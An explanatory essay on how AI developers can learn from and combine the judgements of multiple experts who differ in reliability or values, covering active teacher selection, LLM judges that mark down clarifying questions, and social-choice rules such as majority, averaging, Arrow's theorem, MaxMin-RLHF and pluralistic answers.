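Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that asking a less reliable expert can be more informative than asking the most reliable one. An expert who always picks the better of two options reveals which is better, but not by how much. An expert who sometimes confuses similar options reveals the size of the difference through how often they confuse them. In simulations with 21 teachers, the best strategy was to ask reliable teachers first, to learn the order of the options, and less reliable ones later.

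Freedman gives an example in which the distance between values matters. A system recommends one of two conferences to a student. The first has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and the second has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers. If application papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, the first conference averages 6.6 and the second 5.6. If application papers are worth only 6, the averages are 5.0 and 5.2, so the second conference is better, even though the three types are still ranked in the same order.

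A professor who never errs would give identical answers in both cases. One with a reliability β of 1 would prefer application papers to benchmark papers 95% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so a few dozen answers would be enough to tell the cases apart. But the noisy professor in Freedman's example has a β of 0.01 and would prefer application papers 50.75% and 50.25% of the time, so telling the cases apart would take around 40,000 answers. It would be easier to ask the reliable professor how much better application papers are than benchmark papers.

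Freedman's method, Active Teacher Selection, decides at each step whether to act or to ask a particular teacher. It weighs each teacher's reliability against their fee and plans several steps ahead. On 20 versions of the conference problem, it earned more than methods that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped. If it could choose when to ask but not whom, it usually failed to find the best conference.

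In a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" were a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a PCR test costing $62. Active Teacher Selection found the best vaccine with few tests. A method that vaccinated at random and never tested anyone scored slightly higher because it spent nothing on tests, but it never learned which vaccine worked best. The score leaves out the people who would receive the vaccine after the trial, and the argument for testing depends on them.

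Both methods assume that all the teachers share one goal and differ only in skill. Barnett and colleagues leave teachers with different goals to future work. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) finds the same assumption in earlier methods that divide labelling between experts and cheaper annotators. If doctors belong to two schools of thought, choosing the "most reliable" doctor may mean choosing a school. After ten answers from doctors who share Dr Patel's outlook, an eleventh adds little, and a doctor who shares Dr Moore's outlook could be more informative, even if somewhat careless.

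### Judges that mark down questions

A system may learn not to ask even when a question would be worthwhile. Many developers use a language model as a judge to compare other models' answers. In the MultiPref dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge picked a winner for 74% of the pairs on which people's preferences diverged and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed.

WildBench's judge also tended to favour models that answered over models that asked for clarification or refused. On ambiguous requests, answers that covered several interpretations scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, while answers that asked for clarification scored 6.94. On the divisive prompts where people might disagree about refusing, the judge always preferred the model that complied. Models asked for clarification in six cases and lost five of them.

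Training on these verdicts will teach the policy to stop asking. If a judge prefers the direct answer five times out of six, the learned score gap is ln 5, or 1.61. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a policy that used to ask half the time would ask about once in ten million times. Six cases are too few to estimate the real preference, but training would amplify even a much milder one in the same way.

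The judge is sometimes right, since an answer that covers both interpretations can save the user a step. But a judge who sees only one reply counts the extra step a question adds and never sees how the user's reply could improve the final answer. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) therefore simulates the user's reply and judges the final answer instead. Ties go to the model that answered directly, which discourages needless questions. Judges can also reward asking when it is the behaviour under test, as in *CLAIM* (2026), where both GPT-5 and human raters preferred a model trained to clarify over most of its rivals.

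In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on trivia questions. When told to look for ambiguity, most of the models could identify ambiguous questions, often with 60% to 80% accuracy. When simply given the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers people find helpful, although they did not test that explanation. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the accuracy figures may overstate how well they recognised ambiguity.

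Rewarding a system more for asking questions also has a risk. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose AI system had asked them clarifying questions felt better understood, spent less time checking its response and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to leave an error in place if it concerned something the system had asked them about.

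## What should be done with disagreement that never goes away?

Asking experts questions can correct a misreading or supply a patient's history, but some experts will still disagree because they apply different standards. The developer then needs a rule for turning conflicting judgements into one behaviour. Every training pipeline contains such a rule, even if nobody chose it, because majority votes, averages and outlier filters each settle the conflict differently. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk.

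Language models also apply unstated rules when they choose on behalf of a group. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave three models people's conflicting preferences without saying how to combine them. GPT's choices matched one particular rule 95.5% of the time, compared with 43.9% for Claude and 59.2% for Qwen. When the researchers stated which rule to use, the three models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials.

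### Facts and values

Some lasting disputes are about facts, and those don't need a vote. Suppose three doctors put the risk of a complication at 10%, 20% and 60%, and hospital records later show that it is 25%. Their estimates were off by 15, 5 and 35 percentage points, while their average, 30%, was off by only 5. Averaging helps because

squared error of the average = average squared error of the experts − variance of their estimates

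In this example, that is 25 = 492 − 467, in squared percentage points. The average can still be less accurate than the best expert, and it keeps any error that all the experts share. But the records can show that the third doctor was wrong.

A value judgement has no true figure against which to measure error. Suppose Dr Patel would accept at most 5 needless operations to find one tumour in time, and Dr Moore would accept 20. The average of 12.5 may be a fair compromise, but it is no more accurate than either doctor's answer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) accordingly lists probabilities separately from rankings and grades among the types of input that researchers have studied how to combine.

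Many disputes involve both predictions and standards. Psychiatrist B told Jafari and colleagues that "there's no blood test for a good response", but a trial could measure how many users leave when a chatbot reminds them that it is an AI. Suppose A expects 20% to leave, C expects 2%, and both would accept up to 10%. A trial that found 5% would settle their dispute in favour of the reminder. If B would accept only 1%, B would still object. A single rating mixes an expert's prediction with their standard, so developers have to ask for the two separately.

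### Five experts and three winners

Suppose five doctors agree on all the facts about a patient with back pain and rate three answers from 1 to 10. Answer X is to wait, Y is to have a scan now, and Z is to wait two weeks with a scan already booked.

| Answer | Three doctors | Two doctors | First choices | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 10 | 2 | 5.8 | 3 |
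| Z | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5 |

X wins by majority rule, Y has the highest average, and Z best protects the least satisfied doctor. A standard reward model would also favour X and would put Y last, because its scores follow the Borda count.

Majority rule requires only each doctor's ranking, while averaging requires a one-point difference to mean the same for every doctor. If the developer rescales each doctor's ratings so that the answer they rated lowest scores 0 and the one they rated highest scores 1, the averages become 0.60 for X, 0.40 for Y and 0.42 for Z, and X wins.

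Protecting the least satisfied doctor instead requires the doctors' score levels to be comparable. If the two doctors just rate harshly and all their scores should be 5 points higher, the lowest rating for X rises to 6 and X wins. The order of the averages stays the same, because every answer's average rises by 2 points.

### Majority or average?

Majority rule is attractive because every expert counts equally, no matter how they use the rating scale. With only two options, nobody can gain by voting dishonestly. The main objection is that the same minority can lose every time, even when it cares far more about the outcome than the majority does.

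A vote for one winner can also hide an answer that nearly everyone accepts. *Hidden Consensus* found that at least two-thirds of annotators judged response A acceptable on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73, although C looked marginal when only the top response counted. If a rating of 5 means "acceptable", all five doctors accept Z, three accept X and two accept Y, but a developer who asked only for first choices would not learn this.

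The best argument for the average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify adding up users' utilities. The theorem assumes that both individuals and society choose between gambles according to the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities.

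Ratings from 1 to 10 are not automatically utilities in this sense. To measure a doctor's utility for Z, a developer could describe a gamble between the doctor's favourite and least favourite answers, and ask what chance of getting the favourite would make the gamble as good as getting Z for certain. The three doctors should each say 40%, since 5 is 40% of the way from 3 to 8. This measures how strongly a doctor feels about Z compared with their other options, but it doesn't show whether one doctor's whole range matters more than another's.

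Even with perfect measurements, many people would object to choosing Y over X, because it raises the average by 0.6 points but gives three of the five doctors the answer they like least.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Since rankings avoid the problem of comparing people's ratings, it is natural to look for a better way of combining them. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any such method has a serious limitation, and *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies his theorem to RLHF. With a finite group of people and at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all four of these conditions:

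- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and always gives a complete and transitive group ranking. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- No one person is a dictator, whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

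Majority voting breaks the first condition. If three experts rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB from best to worst, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle like this, because it gives each option a numerical score and scores cannot form a cycle. Standard reward learning always gives a transitive ranking but breaks the third condition. In the earlier panel of five, adding answer C reversed the order of A and B.

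The theorem therefore rules out a reward model built from rankings alone that meets the other three conditions for every possible panel. It does not rule out averaging comparable ratings, because it applies only to methods that take rankings as input. When ratings are averaged, the order of two options depends only on the ratings of those two options, and no doctor is a dictator.

The theorem also does not apply if the system may choose at random. Halpern and colleagues describe the maximal lottery, a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority comparison. For the three experts above, this lottery gives each answer a third of the time. The theorem does not show that cycles are common, either. If all the treatments can be ordered from least to most intervention, and each of an odd number of doctors prefers treatments closer to their own ideal, majority preferences contain no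 cycle.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that differences between voting and reward learning affect how such theorems carry over. One difference is that a reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged. As described earlier, a reward model that is a weighted sum of features can rank one answer below another even though everyone prefers the first. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that certain more flexible reward models, including small neural networks with a fixed width and limits on their parameters, have the same problem.

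Replacing a panel with written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, does not remove the need for an aggregation rule, because the principles can be treated as voters. Unanimity can be restored for weighted sums in an idealised case where the comparisons have equal length and are spread evenly in all directions. Even then, the reward model could contradict a consistent majority ranking.

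### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. They first sort people into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their choices and retraining each model on its own group. Then, at every step of policy training, they find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the policy in that group's favour.

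In tests of MaxMin-RLHF, GPT-4 simulated annotators with two sets of preferences. A single reward model predicted 70.4% of the second group's choices when the groups were the same size, but only 42.0% when the first group was ten times larger. With that unequal data, standard training produced a policy that beat the original model 55.1% of the time by the larger group's standard and 45.1% by the smaller group's. The MaxMin-RLHF policy beat it 57.5% and 60.0% of the time, respectively. With only 50 test prompts, the difference between the two methods for the larger group could easily be due to chance.

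The case for this rule is that nobody should bear a severe loss so that others can gain a little. The main objection is that it ignores how many people are made worse off to prevent that loss. Suppose 999 experts rate X at 8 and Z at 5, and one rates X at 4 and Z at 5. If each expert counts as a group, the rule chooses Z, so 999 people lose 3 points each and one person gains 1 point.

The rule also has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) notes that the method requires training several reward models and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person is not enough to show which of two answers an egalitarian rule should prefer, but two are enough under certain conditions.

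MaxMin-RLHF would not choose Z in the example of the five doctors. It maximizes the lowest group average over all the policy's answers, and a policy that gives X and Y half the time each earns an average of 5.5 from both groups, compared with 5 for Z. Mixing answers this way may be fair over thousands of harmless requests, but for back pain it would mean that two identical patients could get opposite advice by chance. A developer who wants Z has to choose the answer whose lowest rating is highest.

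### The rules on real choices

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compared several rules using real choices about kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. They estimated each participant's preferences, then calculated how much better or worse off each person would be under each rule than if the system chose between the two options at random.

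One of the rules was random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each question and follows that person's choice. Nobody can benefit from exaggerating under this rule, but it lowers the average gain. The table shows how much of the best achievable average gain it lost. The last column shows how well the estimated preferences predicted choices that were not used to estimate them.

| Choices about | Average gain lost | Choices predicted |
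|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss was greatest for trolley problems, where the estimates were least accurate, so some of the apparent disagreement there may be estimation error. The kidney data are more reliable, since participants who saw the same question again chose differently only 6.9% of the time.

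In data on chatbot answers from 2,387 people, choosing the highest average, standard RLHF and random dictatorship would each leave some people worse off than random choices would. A fourth rule, which maximised the average without letting anyone fall below a set floor, prevented these losses, but the average fell further as the floor rose. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people. If the system has to give all five doctors the same answer, a floor of 3 would select Y and a floor of 4 would leave only Z.

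Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, standard RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as random dictatorship. Their result applies to a policy that gives each answer as often as annotators chose it. In practice, training usually amplifies even a narrow majority, so the outcome is much closer to majority rule.

These comparisons are limited because the researchers calculated each rule's effects without training a language model. They also inferred how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so a careless person's losses count for less than a careful person's.

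*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used real votes from chatbot leaderboards to test a way of protecting the worst-off group of users. The method chooses a mix of existing chatbots and guards against changes in the proportions of user groups. Stronger protection raised the win rate on new votes for the worst-off group and slightly lowered it for the best-served groups. On the leaderboard LMArena, it also cut the gap between win rates on old and new votes from about 6% to 2%, so protecting a minority may also make results more stable.

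### Separate models, or one answer with several views

A developer can give each school its own model instead of choosing one answer for everyone. In the example, three doctors would get X and two would get Y, for an average rating of 8.8. This method requires labels linked to experts or schools, but it doesn't require comparing ratings between people. It works best when a choice affects only the user, such as the tone of a story, and it cannot settle decisions that affect several people, such as who receives a kidney.

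Serving different models to different users also requires a way to match them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) suggests using the instructions and settings that chat services already store. Matching is harder when groups overlap, because a user may be both elderly and a cancer survivor but can receive only one model. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a crisis line could give more weight to experts whose outlook suits its callers, whereas a general chatbot cannot know whether the next user is curious or in danger. Letting users choose also has risks. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may reinforce what people already believe, and a delusional user may prefer a model that never disagrees.

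A single answer can instead explain that some doctors would wait and others would scan, and why. This honestly shows the patient where doctors disagree and leaves the trade-off to the patient, who has to live with the result. Researchers call this approach Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such an answer must be valid as well as broad. It should not present a dangerous drug combination as one more point of view. The developer therefore needs a list of defensible views, and the answer depends on who compiles that list.

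An answer can include a view without satisfying the people who hold it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed a 60-question benchmark so that its judge assessed whether an answer included a user's perspective, rather than whether the user would feel represented. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead judges an answer by how much people on opposing sides approve of it.

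Experts therefore have to rate the combined answer itself. If all five doctors gave it a 7, it would beat X, Y and Z on both the average and the lowest rating. If they found it evasive and gave it a 4, Z would be better on both measures. The main objection to combined answers is that some situations need one clear instruction, as when a user is suicidal and should not have to choose between schools of psychiatry.

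### Who decides?

The last option is to name an authority, such as a clinic's medical director or a professional body, to set the standard. This suits cases where the system must act consistently and someone must answer for the result. It doesn't require comparable ratings, and the authority doesn't have to claim that the dissenting experts are mistaken. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can find a correct answer when standards conflict, but a director can still decide which standard a clinic will follow.

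The authority may be wrong or unrepresentative. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and community health workers may judge an answer differently from psychiatrists, so appointing only psychiatrists already favours one side. A formula does not avoid this problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that whoever sets its weights and floors gains power over the outcome, and that choosing annotators already sets the weights in standard RLHF.

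A named authority can at least publish the standard and the reasons for it. If a clinic adopted psychiatrist C's requirement for an explicit reminder, the developer could check that every answer included one. A and B would know that the clinic had overruled them, and could ask it to reconsider if users started to leave.
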